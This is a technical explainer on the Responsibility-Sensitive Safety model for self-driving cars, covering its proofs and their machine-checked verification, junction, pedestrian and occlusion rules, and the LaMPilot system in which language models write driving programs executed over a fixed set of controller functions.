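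Lemma 5 assumes that every car complies, which no single car can ensure. Part of the guarantee still holds when only the ego vehicle complies. The single-lane version of the proof assumes only that the car in front does not brake harder than a_max,brake and does not reverse. If both assumptions hold, a compliant ego vehicle will never run into the car in front, however badly that car is otherwise driven.

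Beside and behind the ego vehicle, the guarantee is about responsibility, because the ego vehicle's compliance cannot stop another driver from ignoring the rules and hitting it from the side. RSS holds a car responsible for an accident if it broke its proper response beforehand. By Lemma 5, whenever two cars that can see each other collide, at least one of them broke its proper response, so if the ego vehicle complied, the other car is responsible. Roohi and colleagues also state as a theorem that a car that follows the rules will not be held responsible. They call this obvious, and it does follow from the definition of responsibility alone. Lemma 5 is the substantive result, because it rules out a collision between two compliant cars that can see each other.

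### Checking one pair of cars at a time

The proof covers two cars at a time, and the software can work the same way. A car with 20 others around it calculates its proper response to each one separately, then follows the strictest of the 20 sets of limits. If the response to one car ahead permits acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and the response to another requires braking at 4 m/s² or harder, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these star-shape calculations because the pairs radiate from the car making them.

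The required responses work only if their limits never contradict each other. Every car ahead sets a ceiling on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle can obey all the ceilings by obeying the lowest. A car close behind sets a floor, since the ego vehicle must not brake harder than a_max,brake. Because a_min,brake (usually 4 m/s²) is smaller than a_max,brake (usually 8 m/s²), the ego vehicle can satisfy both limits by braking at any rate between them. The safe-distance proof depends on the same assumption. Sideways, the ego vehicle must not drift towards a neighbour on either side, so it can drive straight on between two neighbours.

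Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that also requires the front car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. The existing proof would no longer hold, because a car in the middle of a queue might have to both accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. To resolve such conflicts, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computing, and someone would have to find a different proof. Anyone who adds a duty to RSS therefore has to check it against all the existing ones, even if it looks sensible by itself.

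### When the other driver does not comply

In the reckless cut-in described above, the ego vehicle's only basic duty is not to move towards the other car. The last of the five common-sense rules requires more, and RSS makes that rule exact by adding a duty to evade.

The ego vehicle first needs to predict what the other car will do. RSS uses a deliberately simple forecast, called the naive prediction, which assumes that the other car keeps its current acceleration. If the other car is slowing down, the forecast has it continue until it stops and then stay stopped. The same applies to movement across the lane.

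An evasive manoeuvre is a plan for the next T seconds in which the ego vehicle avoids a collision with the predicted car and is out of danger at the end. The ego vehicle may brake, move away to the side or do both. The manoeuvre is legal if it starts within the ego vehicle's proper response to every other road user and its accelerations stay within the normal limits throughout. Because of the first condition, the ego vehicle may not swerve into one road user to avoid another. When another car has broken its proper response and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists, the ego vehicle must carry one out.

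Under Intel's suggested limit of 0.2 m/s² for lateral acceleration, a car would take 5.5 seconds to move 3 metres to the side, so it will mostly avoid collisions by braking rather than swerving. Hard braking should not endanger a car behind that follows the rules, because that car has already left room for the one ahead to brake at a_max,brake.

The formal duty to evade can also begin late, because a driver who is still within the response time has not yet broken any rule. In the earlier lateral example, the human driver is beside the ego vehicle and drifting towards it at 0.5 metres per second when the gap falls to the safe distance of 2.1 metres. With a response time of 2 seconds, that driver may keep drifting and even accelerate sideways at 0.2 m/s². After 2 seconds the other car has crossed 1.4 of the 2.1 metres and is moving sideways at 0.9 metres per second. If it continues, it will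 hit the ego vehicle about 0.8 seconds later. Braking at 8 m/s² for 0.8 seconds would make the ego vehicle fall back by only about 2.6 metres, less than the length of a car. By the time the duty to evade could apply, the ego vehicle would have no manoeuvre left that avoids the collision. RSS allows the ego vehicle to brake sooner, and a sensible driving policy would do so, but the rule does not require it.

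### Rules as assumptions and guarantees

The RSS paper states its rules in terms of motion and acceleration. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the rules are not written in a formal logic, so nobody can mechanically derive their consequences. It rewrites them in deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, so that a car is obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively.

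Hasuo takes his structure from the logic of computer programs. He requires each pair of condition and response to meet two requirements. The first, safety, is that carrying out the response leads to no collision if the condition holds when the response begins. The second, responsibility, is that the car carrying out the response respects the five principles, such as not cutting in recklessly.

The proof that one car meets the safety requirement assumes that the other cars respect the principles. The responsibility requirement guarantees that this car respects them too, so the proofs for the other cars can rely on it. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It allows RSS to prove things about traffic in which each car depends on all the others. It also helps locate the problem when a proof fails in practice, because every accident between cars that appear to comply must involve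 a broken assumption.

Hasuo proves the safety requirement for two cars in one lane. He gives only an informal argument for responsibility, because the principles have no exact definition. In a single lane, two of the five principles follow from safety and the other three do not arise. A proof for a wider road would first need a definition of "recklessly". Some assumptions do not correspond to any principle. For example, Hasuo excludes the case where a comet hits the car in front and stops it instantly, on the ground that nobody would hold the following driver responsible.

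*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a follow-up from his group, describes a logic for such proofs called dFHL. Its statements have four parts: a condition P that holds at the start, a driving program α, a goal Q that holds when the program ends, and a property S that holds throughout. If S is "no collision" and Q is "stopped at the chosen place", one proof shows that the car avoids a crash and reaches that place. Basic RSS leaves out the goal, so a car that never moved would satisfy it.

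Proofs in this logic can be combined. If one manoeuvre is proved safe and ends in a condition from which another is proved safe, then doing one after the other is safe. The group used this to derive a rule for pulling over across several lanes by splitting the task into smaller ones. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same logic for intersections, which need their own rule and proof.

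### What happens when the car sees late

In the RSS paper, a car may be slow to react, but it always has the current positions and speeds of other cars. Roohi and colleagues wrote a version for a straight road in which every observation can be up to ρ seconds old. They argue that cars following the rules can then crash. The safe distance allows for only one delay of ρ, but in their model a car might detect the danger ρ seconds late and then take another ρ seconds to react. The argument is informal, and they say they do not know how best to repair the rules.

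The obvious repair is to let ρ stand for the whole delay, from the event on the road to the moment the brakes engage. This should restore the guarantee if the delay is constant, but it lengthens the safe distance. In the 30-metres-per-second example, adding half a second for seeing to the half second for reacting raises the distance from 79 to 103 metres. Delays that vary from one observation to the next are harder to handle, because two cars may compute different times for the start of the danger and so reach different results about which of them had to respond. For that reason, Roohi and colleagues leave open whether every accident still has at least one responsible party.

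They offered these questions as a challenge to makers of verification software. None of the nine automatic tools they examined could express the problem. They also found faults in the version of RSS they worked from. Read literally, it never let a rear car drive forward again after stopping in a dangerous situation. In the current text, the duty to brake ends once the distance is safe.

### Proofs checked by computer

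In *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP* (2021), Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff checked RSS for any number of cars in a single lane. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. They added the lateral case in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP* (2023).

The result is correct, but the original proof is flawed. One of its arguments, as Crisafulli and colleagues reconstruct it, is that two braking cars cannot have collided during an interval if the same car is in front at the beginning and the end. They show braking curves that meet these conditions and still cross. The original proof also mentions, but does not address, the abrupt change in a braking car's motion when it stops. Koopman and colleagues had found a related gap in 2019, for a rear car with better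 brakes than the car in front.

The new proof uses a smaller distance than the safe distance. It is the difference between the two cars' braking distances, with no response time included. For two cars at 30 metres per second that brake at 4 and 8 m/s², this is 56 metres, against a safe distance of 79. In a dangerous situation the gap is below the safe distance, but the proof shows that a compliant rear car never lets it fall below the smaller distance, which changes with the cars' speeds. The smaller distance is never negative, so the cars never collide.

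The single-lane proof took 700 lines for two cars and only about 100 more for any number of cars, as the RSS paper had predicted. Crisafulli and colleagues found the lateral case very complex, although the RSS paper treats it as straightforward. They had to distinguish 64 cases, mainly because cars can move sideways in either direction, whereas the single-lane proof deals only with forward speeds.

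They also proved that a shorter distance is safe. Their variant of the formula, RSS+, replaces the rear car's maximum acceleration with the acceleration the car has chosen. At 110 km/h with a response time of 1 second, their parameters give a safe distance of 90 metres under the standard formula and 69 metres under RSS+ for a car at constant speed. With a response time of 0.03 seconds, the two distances are nearly equal, at 40 and 39 metres.

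Intel rejected a similar shortcut, partly because a car can gain speed on a downhill slope. The proof of RSS+ does not address that objection, because it assumes that only the chosen acceleration affects the car. It also assumes that sensors are perfect and that all cars follow the same strategy and stay in their lanes.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a different prover, KeYmaera X, which is designed for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the controller compares the gap with the safe distance and chooses an acceleration that RSS permits, the cars move until the next decision, and the loop repeats. The model doesn't specify which permitted acceleration the controller chooses, so the proof covers every controller that stays within the RSS limits, for any number of repetitions of the loop.

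They gave machine-checked proofs of four theorems. Two show that cars which follow the rules do not collide, whether they are driving in the same direction or towards each other. The other two show that the safe distances are the shortest possible for the assumed worst case. If the starting gap is any shorter, some permitted behaviour of the two cars ends in a collision. Like the original proof, the model requires a_min,brake to be smaller than a_max,brake.

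Strauss and Mitsch then turned the model into running code. They replaced each choice the model left open with a definite one and proved, for an example controller, that the result stays within the original limits. They compiled programs of this kind to Python using rules they had proved correct. The proof assumes that Python's numbers are exact, although Python rounds them. They say interval arithmetic could close this gap.

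For code without such a proof, they used a tool called ModelPlex to derive monitors from the model. A monitor checks whether the model permits each decision. If the gap is safe, any acceleration within the car's limits passes, and if it is unsafe, the rear car must be braking at a_min,brake or harder, or be standing still. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash that followed. Such a monitor works the same way whoever wrote the code, so it could also check a program written by a language model.

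Strauss and Mitsch do not cover the lateral case. They explain that a car must stop before it can reverse, which lets them treat each longitudinal direction separately, but it can switch from drifting left to drifting right without pausing. Crisafulli and colleagues proved the lateral case separately from the longitudinal one and left two-dimensional roads to future work. Neither study therefore checks the full Lemma 5, which considers both distances together and bases the response on which one became unsafe last. The combined case still depends on the 2017 proof, which was done by hand.

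*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a more recent machine-checked proof that cars on a highway do not collide, however long they drive. It allows for varying reaction times and braking, but again covers only a single lane. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) is about a controller in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and not about RSS. It gives machine-checked proofs that the modelled vehicle stays safe and can reach its target. The proofs it builds on were written for an earlier version of KeYmaera X and used commands that newer releases lack, so the researchers had to redo them all from scratch.

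## Junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users

Lemma 5 covers roads whose lanes all follow the same course. At a junction the routes cross, so it is not obvious what "in front" means for a car approaching from the left. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure each car's position along its own route and compare how far the two cars are from the area where the routes overlap. In Mobileye's guide, the car nearer to that area is the one in front.

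The longitudinal distance between two cars on crossing routes is safe if any of these conditions holds:

1. The car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other route, even if it accelerates for its whole response time and then brakes only at a_min,brake. If neither car has priority, both must be able to stop.
2. One car is in front, and if it braked at a_max,brake, the other could stop while staying behind it.
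3. The times at which the two cars could reach a shared point do not overlap.

With the parameter values of the first worked example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second meets the first condition if it is at least 40 metres from the other route. The third condition covers the remaining cases, such as a crowded junction. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second. One is 5 metres long, and its front is 7 metres short of a shared point. Even if it brakes at 8 m/s² from the start, its back clears the point within 1.2 seconds. The other car is 30 metres from the point and needs at least 2.3 seconds to reach it, so the times do not overlap.

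As on ordinary lanes, the proper response depends on what last made the situation safe.

| Last safe because | Response after the response time |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could stop | That car brakes, and the car with priority may drive normally |
| The rear car could stay behind the front car | The rear car brakes, even if it has priority, and the front car may drive normally |
| The arrival times did not overlap | Both cars brake, along and across their routes |

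A safe lateral distance would also do, but Mobileye treats the lateral distance between crossing routes as essentially always unsafe.

### Right of way is given, not taken

In RSS, a green light only gives a route priority over one with a red light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the limits of priority with a car that is stuck in a junction on red while another approaches on green. The stuck car is in front, so the second condition applies, and the approaching car has to brake despite its green light. At 15 metres per second, it has to start braking when the gap falls to about 40 metres.

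A moving car that runs a red light is a harder case. Suppose the ego vehicle has a green light and is 35 metres from the crossing when the other car, 40 metres away on its own route, passes the last point at which it was certain to stop. Both are travelling at 15 metres per second. Because the first condition was the last to make the situation safe, the other car must brake and the ego vehicle may drive normally. If neither brakes, they collide in less than three seconds. Half a second after the other car passes that point, it has failed to make its proper response. The ego vehicle is still 27.5 metres from the crossing and can stop within 22 metres, including the distance it travels during another half second of reaction time. However, only the separate duty to evade requires it to prevent the collision. Intel's library omits that duty, and its documentation acknowledges that the car with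 priority is not forced to brake in such a case.

RSS can also assign all the blame to the driver with priority. If a car pulls out far enough ahead of another, only the car behind has a duty to brake, so it alone is responsible for a crash. Mobileye concedes that people would often blame the car that pulled out as well, but replies that a self-driving car will never insist on its priority. That does not help when the self-driving car is the one that pulls out, because RSS may then clear it when most people would blame it.

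Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) found another gap when they translated the common-sense rules into a logic of obligation in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, the forerunner of *Algorithmic Ethics*. The right-of-way rule forbids taking the right of way but does not require anyone to give it, so traffic at a complete standstill complies. They add a duty on the group of cars as a whole to let one of them go, which the formal definitions of RSS do not contain.

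The prohibition itself was also difficult to state. In the first version, no car may proceed unless every other car has given way. A car sliding on a wet road cannot stop, so it can comply only by making every other car give way, which it cannot control. The second version says that a car must not proceed unless it has been granted the right of way. The car must still either hold back or be given way, so the sliding car still seems to have an impossible duty.

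### Car parks

The roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe has no clear lanes, but each car has a route, so the rules above apply. A car park has no routes, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead compare sets of trajectories, the paths through space and time that each car might take.

Each car has a braking set and a continue-forward set. In both, the driver can turn the steering wheel within limits during the response time, and the car then follows a circle whose radius is its speed divided by the rate at which its heading changes. For example, a car moving at 5 metres per second and turning at 0.5 radians per second follows a circle of radius 10 metres. In the braking set the car slows to a stop on this circle, and in the continue-forward set it may also keep accelerating.

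The distance between two cars is safe if no braking trajectory of one collides with any braking trajectory of the other. It is also safe if only one of the cars could avoid a collision by braking while the other continued. In that case, only that car has to brake if the situation becomes dangerous. Once both cars have stopped, either may drive off in a direction that leads away from the other.

A braking car stays on its own circle and does not steer away from the other car. If its response depended on where the other car was, a car between two others could have contradictory duties.

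Computing these sets exactly would take too long on the road. Intel's library instead samples some of the possible trajectories and joins the results into polygons. According to its documentation, these simplifications may cause invalid responses.

### Pedestrians

RSS models cars as moving along circular paths, but for pedestrians it limits how quickly they can change direction and assumes that in an emergency they continue in a straight line after the response time. A pedestrian who is standing still might set off in any direction.

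Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, and cars have it on a fast road with a pavement. At a crossing with lights, priority changes with the signal. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may assume that they will stay on the pavement. If they step out anyway while the car is at least a safe distance away, the car must brake. At 50 km/h, that distance is about 35 metres with the values used above. If they step out closer than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

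Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out two distances for pedestrians, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds and a rate of 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking. The first is for a person standing on a residential road, who moves 0.25 metres and reaches 1 m/s during the response time, then takes another 0.25 metres to stop. Cars must therefore be able to stay 0.5 metres away.

The second is for a person running at 10 km/h. The paper gives roughly 15 metres, but the same formula gives about 5.2. The runner covers 1.6 metres in the response time, reaches 3.8 metres per second and stops in another 3.6 metres. The error may come from squaring the speed without dividing by twice the braking rate, which gives 15.3 metres with the paper's rounded figures. The October 2018 revision still contains the 15-metre figure, and Mobileye's guide repeats it.

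### Hidden road users

Suppose a car is leaving a car park and a building blocks its view of the street. If the car had to allow for a hidden car approaching at any speed, it could never pull out. Human drivers creep forward until they can see, and they assume that nobody is approaching unreasonably fast. Section 3.9 of the RSS paper turns this assumption into a definition.

The exposure time, t, is the first moment at which nothing blocks the line between two road users. If the situation is already dangerous at t, it has a danger threshold time, t_b, during which they were still hidden from each other. For each of them, take the average speed along and across its route from t_b to t. The situation is unreasonable if, for either road user,

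v_long is outside [v_long,low, v_long,high] or v_lat is outside [v_lat,low, v_lat,high]

The limits can differ between the two. They depend on the place, on who has priority and possibly on other conditions.

A car must respond properly to everyone it can see. It must also respond as if every hidden position might contain a road user moving at any speed, unless a road user there at that speed would make the situation unreasonable. Other road users rely on the same rule, so a car must not emerge from a hidden place at a speed they are entitled to rule out.

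For a street with a limit of 30 km/h, the original version of the paper suggests assuming that hidden cars travel at no more than 60 km/h. A car approaching at that speed needs 48 metres to stop, so the emerging car needs to see about that far. Under the assumption that everyone keeps to the limit, 15 metres would be enough.

The choice of speed matters even more with children. The original paper considers a child who runs out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h and comes into view when the moving car is 0.3 metres short of the child's path. Using the mistaken 15 metres, which is wider than most residential roads, it concludes that cars anywhere on the road would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second. With the correct 5.2 metres, this limit applies only to cars within that distance of the parked ones, which still includes nearly all cars on a narrow street.

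Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this too defensive. In their first solution, a car was not responsible if it braked promptly and its average speed, from exposure to collision, was lower than the pedestrian's. A car passing at a sideways distance x from the hidden spot could then safely claim to be blameless at a constant speed of up to

v_max = a_min,brake × (−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x / a_min,brake))

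At a distance of 2 metres this is 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h. The rule made a running child responsible for being hit by a slower car. It remains in Mobileye's guide, but the 2018 revision instead uses the general rule about unreasonable speeds and allows the assumption that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in. How slowly the car must drive then depends entirely on the limit someone chooses for the pedestrian's speed. A pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second can stop within 1.75 metres, so a car 2 metres from the parked cars would not have to slow down, but it would have to drive very slowly if hidden pedestrians might run at 10 km/h.

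Gassmann (2022), in *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users*, placed virtual road users in hidden areas and applied RSS to them. The car drove cautiously, and the remaining risk depended on the attributes of the virtual road users and on the RSS parameters. Conservative parameters did not always make the car less useful, and in some scenarios they might make it more useful.

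### An accident with nobody to blame

The vehicle in front can also hide a hazard. If the ego vehicle had to allow for a stationary car just ahead of that vehicle, the safe following distance at 30 metres per second would rise from 79 metres to 135. RSS avoids this by also treating as unreasonable any situation that two road users could not have reached if both had always responded properly. The ego vehicle may therefore assume that the car in front is not about to hit anything, because a car that followed the rules would already be slowing down for an obstacle.

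If the car in front has broken the rules, it may swerve at the last moment and leave the ego vehicle too close to a stationary car to stop. The ego vehicle made a permitted assumption, the stationary car did nothing, and the car that swerved was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no one is clearly responsible for such an accident.

They then prove that it cannot happen if everyone complies. Their Lemma 6 works outwards from road users 10 centimetres apart, who must be able to see each other. According to the proof, if two road users further apart cannot see each other, a third must be between them and responding properly to both. This step does not work for a building, which is one of the paper's own examples of an obstruction but is not a road user and does not respond to anything. The published proof therefore covers views blocked by traffic but not blind corners,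 which need a further argument.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object more generally to checking one pair of cars at a time. A driver who keeps braking for no reason might cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car to hit that second car. RSS requires the first driver to avoid only their own collisions. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic, failing to refrain from causing an accident is the same as causing it, so they conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others. The examples are convincing, but they don't fully support the formal argument. In this logic, a driver "sees to" an accident only if it happens no matter what the others do, and in the braking example an attentive third driver could have stopped. The last-moment swerve is a better example, because the driver behind may be unable to avoid a crash.

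### How vague are the rules?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the rules on limited visibility and avoidable accidents as "too vague for formalization", and *Algorithmic Ethics* left them out again a year later. The one-line principles are too vague to formalize, but the RSS paper defines both the response to hidden road users and the evasive manoeuvre in terms of speeds, times and accelerations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had deliberately kept the physics of driving out of their logic, so they could not have used those definitions as they stand.

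They have a point, though, because the definition for hidden road users gives no values for its speed limits. Two engineers could both follow it and have their cars pass the same row of parked vehicles at very different speeds. Even a rule that the logicians did translate was ambiguous. In 2020 they took the principle that a car need not wait forever for a perfect gap to mean that a car must sometimes force its way in, but in 2021 they took it to mean that a car may do so.

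### What the software has to know

On an ordinary road, an RSS check needs little more than positions, speeds and a record of when each distance became unsafe. At a junction, it also needs each car's route and which car has priority. Intel's *ad-rss-lib* relies on other software to specify whether two vehicles share a road, are on crossing roads or are in an unstructured area, and which, if either, has priority. Any function that checks a junction for a generated program needs the same information.

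Intel gives an example of how to get it from a digital map and the current state of the traffic lights. The ego vehicle's route is usually known, but another car at a crossroads might turn left, turn right or go straight, so the software checks every route that car could take. Places where a lane ends or two lanes merge also count as junctions, because the cars there cannot avoid coming close sideways.

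To handle hidden road users, the software would need data on which areas its sensors cannot see and what could plausibly be in them. Intel's library receives a list of detected objects, which contains neither, and it does not implement the rule for hidden road users. It also lacks the evasive manoeuvre, partly because it has no record of where there is free space to drive. These are the same two rules that the logicians omit, though the reasons here are more practical.

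Simulation can hide how much of this information a real car would lack. The open-source driving simulator CARLA supports the library's rules for junctions and pedestrians, but it gives the RSS sensor ground-truth data, which a car on the road never has.

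## LaMPilot, a fixed set of functions for generated driving programs

LaMPilot is an add-on to a self-driving system. The system's conventional planning and control software still handles the moment-to-moment driving. Ma and colleagues at Purdue University, two other American universities and Toyota's InfoTech Labs published the first version of their paper in December 2023 and presented a revised version at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2024. The two versions describe the role of RSS differently.

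LaMPilot runs in an extended version of HighwayEnv, a simulator for research on driving decisions. The language model receives a description of the traffic generated directly from the simulator's data, so the description contains no sensing errors, as with CARLA's RSS sensor.

### From the instruction to the controls

The prompt combines the documentation of the functions (A), the passenger's instruction (I) and the description of the driving context (C). From these, the language model ℓ produces its reasoning R and a program P:

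[R, P] = ℓ([A, I, C])

The documentation describes each function's inputs, outputs, usage and underlying logic. The context is a few plain sentences. In the overtaking example, they give the ego vehicle's speed and lane, the number of lanes, and the distance and speed of the car in front. An ordinary language model can read this without extra training.

In some setups, Ma and colleagues also included three programs written by a programmer in the prompt. They also had a person comment on the model's programs so that the model could revise them. Once the person is satisfied, the system saves the program in a library and retrieves it when a similar instruction comes up. Reuse reduces the amount of untested code, but the person has approved only how the program behaved in the traffic they saw.

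To run a program, LaMPilot passes its text to `exec`, a Python function that executes text as code. One dictionary supplies the functions that the program may call, and another, empty at first, receives the finished policy. By default, `exec` also gives the program Python's built-in functions, including the one that imports other code. The conference version of LaMPilot describes no filter like the one in *Code as Policies*, so perhaps programs keep to the listed functions only because the prompt mentions no others.

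The simplest programs finish at once. To slow down by 5 metres per second, one line is enough:

`set_target_speed(get_target_speed() - 5)`

Overtaking takes longer, so the model writes a generator, a Python function that can pause. A generator runs until it reaches `yield`, returns a value, then continues from the same place when the caller resumes it. In LaMPilot the usual line is `yield autopilot()`. The autopilot calculates the controls for one step, and the program pauses while the car moves. When the program resumes, it can look up the new positions and speeds.

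If a program raises an exception (an error during execution), for example by calling a function that does not exist, the ego vehicle switches to a predefined autopilot mode. An endless loop does not trigger this switch, because Python doesn't treat it as an error. The simulated traffic moves only while the program is paused at a `yield`, so if the overtaking program's waiting loop had none, it would keep checking the same unchanged traffic forever.

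A program can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a later overview from Purdue and Toyota, gives "Move to the middle lane and drive at 30 mph" as a typical instruction. LaMPilot's scene descriptions use metres per second. If the model did not convert the units, its program would set a target speed of 30 metres per second, or 67 mph, without raising an exception.

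### Why the language model stays out of fast control

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so long answers take a long time. For this reason, Ma and colleagues don't use the model for urgent tasks such as collision avoidance. Cui and colleagues put the typical delay at several seconds and call it a safety risk.

Newer models still have this problem. In the cone-course test of 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues measured the time from a model's previous tool call to its next motion command. The median was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, the fastest of the four models, and 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1, the slowest. At 31.1 metres per second, the speed in the overtaking example, a car travels 152 metres in 4.9 seconds and 690 metres in 22.2 seconds. Those models also had to interpret camera images, so writing a short program from a text description might be quicker,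 but it would still be hard to match the half-second response time in the first RSS example.

In LaMPilot the delay comes before the program starts, so on a real road the description would be out of date by then. The overtaking program handles this well by looking up the current values as it runs. If it had copied the 44.9 metres and 31.1 metres per second from the description, it would act on outdated values.

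### What the functions offer

Ma and colleagues sort the functions into four groups. Ego functions report the state of the ego vehicle, perception functions report lanes and other vehicles, navigation functions plan a route to a destination, and control functions turn the program's choices into low-level signals. These are some of the functions available to a program:

| Function | What it does |
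|---|---|
| `get_target_speed` | Returns the speed the ego vehicle is aiming for |
| `detect_front_vehicle_in` | Returns the vehicle ahead in a given lane, if there is one |
| `get_distance_between_vehicles` | Returns the distance between two vehicles, with a sign that shows which is ahead |
| `is_safe_enter(lane, safe_decel=5)` | Returns true or false for a move into the lane |
| `set_target_speed` | Changes the speed to aim for |
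| `set_target_lane` | Changes the lane to aim for |
| `set_desired_time_headway` | Changes how many seconds of headway to keep |
| `autopilot` | Works out the controls for one step |

The program sets targets, and the controller works out how to reach them. Later systems divide this work differently. In *MILD* (2026), the language model fills in a fixed form with a short list of high-level actions, and any explicit throttle, brake or steering command makes the whole output invalid. *ADRD* (2025) gives generated code a larger role. Its model writes a Python function that receives observations and controls the simulated car, and people can inspect it as a decision tree.

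A fixed set of functions also limits what a program can do. Li and colleagues trace this point to *Code as Policies*, whose programs could use only what the perception functions described and the control functions allowed. A driving program cannot wait for a cyclist to pass if no function reports cyclists. Li and colleagues also describe Language to Rewards, a robot system that avoids ready-made movements. Its language model sets the parameters of a scoring rule, and a conventional optimiser finds movements that score well. The system solved 90 per cent of its tasks, compared with 50 per cent for a version with fixed functions. But in a car, a mistake in the scoring rule could affect every movement, including braking.

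### The Intelligent Driver Model

By default, LaMPilot's autopilot follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard car-following formula from traffic simulation. As *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* explains, its inputs are the car's own speed, the gap to the car in front and the difference in speed, and its output is an acceleration. Farama's *Behavior*, part of the documentation for HighwayEnv, gives the formula as

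dv/dt = a [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d* / d)²]

with

d* = d₀ + T v + v Δv / (2 √(a b))

Here v is the car's speed, d is the distance to the car in front, and Δv is the closing speed, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. The other symbols are settings, and LaMPilot may not use HighwayEnv's default values for them.

| Symbol | Meaning | HighwayEnv default |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | target speed | varies |
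| a | hardest acceleration the driver wants | 3 m/s² |
| b | hardest braking the driver wants | 5 m/s² |
| d₀ | distance to keep in a traffic jam, including one car length of 5 m | 10 m |
| T | desired time headway | 1.5 s |
| δ | how sharply acceleration fades near the target speed | 4 |

On an empty road, the last term in the brackets disappears. A car at rest accelerates at 3 m/s², a car at half its target speed still accelerates at 2.8 m/s², and a car at its target speed holds steady. With a car in front, the last term depends on how the actual distance d compares with the desired distance d*. If the two are equal and the ego vehicle is at its target speed, it brakes at 3 m/s². If the actual distance is only half the desired distance, the last term is four times as large as when they are equal.

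The desired distance grows with closing speed. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the desired distance is 55 metres if the car ahead is moving at the same speed and 94 metres if it is moving at 20 metres per second.

In the overtaking example, both cars are travelling at 31.1 metres per second, so the desired distance is 10 + 1.5 × 31.1, or 56.7 metres, but the actual distance is 44.9. If the ego vehicle's target speed is also 31.1, the formula gives a braking rate of 4.8 m/s². If the program raises the target to 46.7, the rate falls to 2.4 m/s², although the gap and both cars' speeds are the same. The formula adds the effects of the target speed and the gap, so a higher target cancels some of the braking. A generated program can therefore make the car brake less behind another vehicle without calling any function that explicitly controls braking.

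With these defaults, a higher target speed can reduce braking by at most 3 m/s². At very short distances the gap term is far larger, so the car brakes hard whatever the target speed. Outside the formula, Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* also limits the final acceleration to between −6 and 6 m/s² and caps the target speed at the lane's speed limit, if the lane has one.

The program can influence the desired distance more directly through `set_desired_time_headway`, which changes T. If a passenger asks the car to follow more closely and the program sets T to half a second, the desired distance in the example falls from 56.7 to 25.6 metres.

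### The overtaking program, line by line

In the published example, the passenger says, "Go around the car in front of you using the right lane". The model first writes a seven-step plan, then the program. The table goes through the program from top to bottom.

| Part of the program | What the generated code settles | What the fixed functions settle |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the ego vehicle, its lane, the lane to the right and the vehicle in front | Which lanes and which vehicle matter | Where the lanes are, and which vehicle counts as the one in front |
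| If there is no right lane or no vehicle in front, `say` so and return | To give up instead of trying another way | Whether the lane and the vehicle exist |
| Loop: test `is_safe_enter(right_lane)` | To keep asking for as long as it takes | Whether the lane is safe to enter at this moment |
| `yield autopilot()` while the answer is false | To keep driving in the meantime | Steering and acceleration for one step |
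| `set_target_lane(right_lane)`, then leave the loop | To go at the first "true" | The path into the lane |
| Loop: test whether the distance to the other car is negative | To continue while the other car is ahead | The distance and its sign |
| `set_target_speed(get_speed_of(target_vehicle) * 1.5)` | How fast to aim | How quickly to accelerate, and any cap on speed |
| `yield autopilot()`, or leave the loop once level | When the task is over | Steering and acceleration for one step |

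The plan and the code differ in one detail. The plan is to look for a vehicle "within 100 meters", but the code passes no range to `detect_front_vehicle_in`, so any limit has to come from the function itself.

There is no `yield` between setting the lane and setting the speed, so the car gets both targets in the same step. Its target speed becomes 46.7 m/s while it is still directly behind the other car. The generated code does not handle this, but HighwayEnv's controller does. During a lane change, it calculates the IDM acceleration for both the old lane and the new one, and uses the lower value. With the default settings, the car would first brake at 2.4 m/s², then accelerate at about the same rate once the controller considered only the new lane, if that lane were clear.

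After `is_safe_enter` returns true, the program never calls it again, although the car may need several seconds to change lanes. HighwayEnv's automatic lane-changing routine does check later, and abandons a lane change if another vehicle is moving into the same lane too close ahead. But that routine also picks lanes by itself, so a system that lets a program pick them might well switch the whole routine off.

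The fixed functions affect the result most in how they handle the target speed of 168 km/h. With the default settings and no speed limit, the ego vehicle overtakes in about 7 seconds from a 44.9-metre gap in a clear lane, reaching roughly 150 km/h by the end. With a limit of 120 km/h, the controller caps the target and overtaking takes about 23 seconds. If the limit is no higher than the other car's speed, the ego vehicle never gets past. The program has no line for that case, so it would keep running until something else stopped it. In LaMPilot's benchmark, the simulation ends after 60 seconds.

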